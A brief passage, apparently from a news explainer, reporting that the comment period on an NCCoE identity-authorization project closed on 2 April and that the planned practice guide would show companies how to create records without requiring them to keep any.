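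The comment period closed on 2 April. The planned result is a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products, according to Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity authorization standards*. The guide could show companies how to create these records, but it wouldn't require them to keep any.
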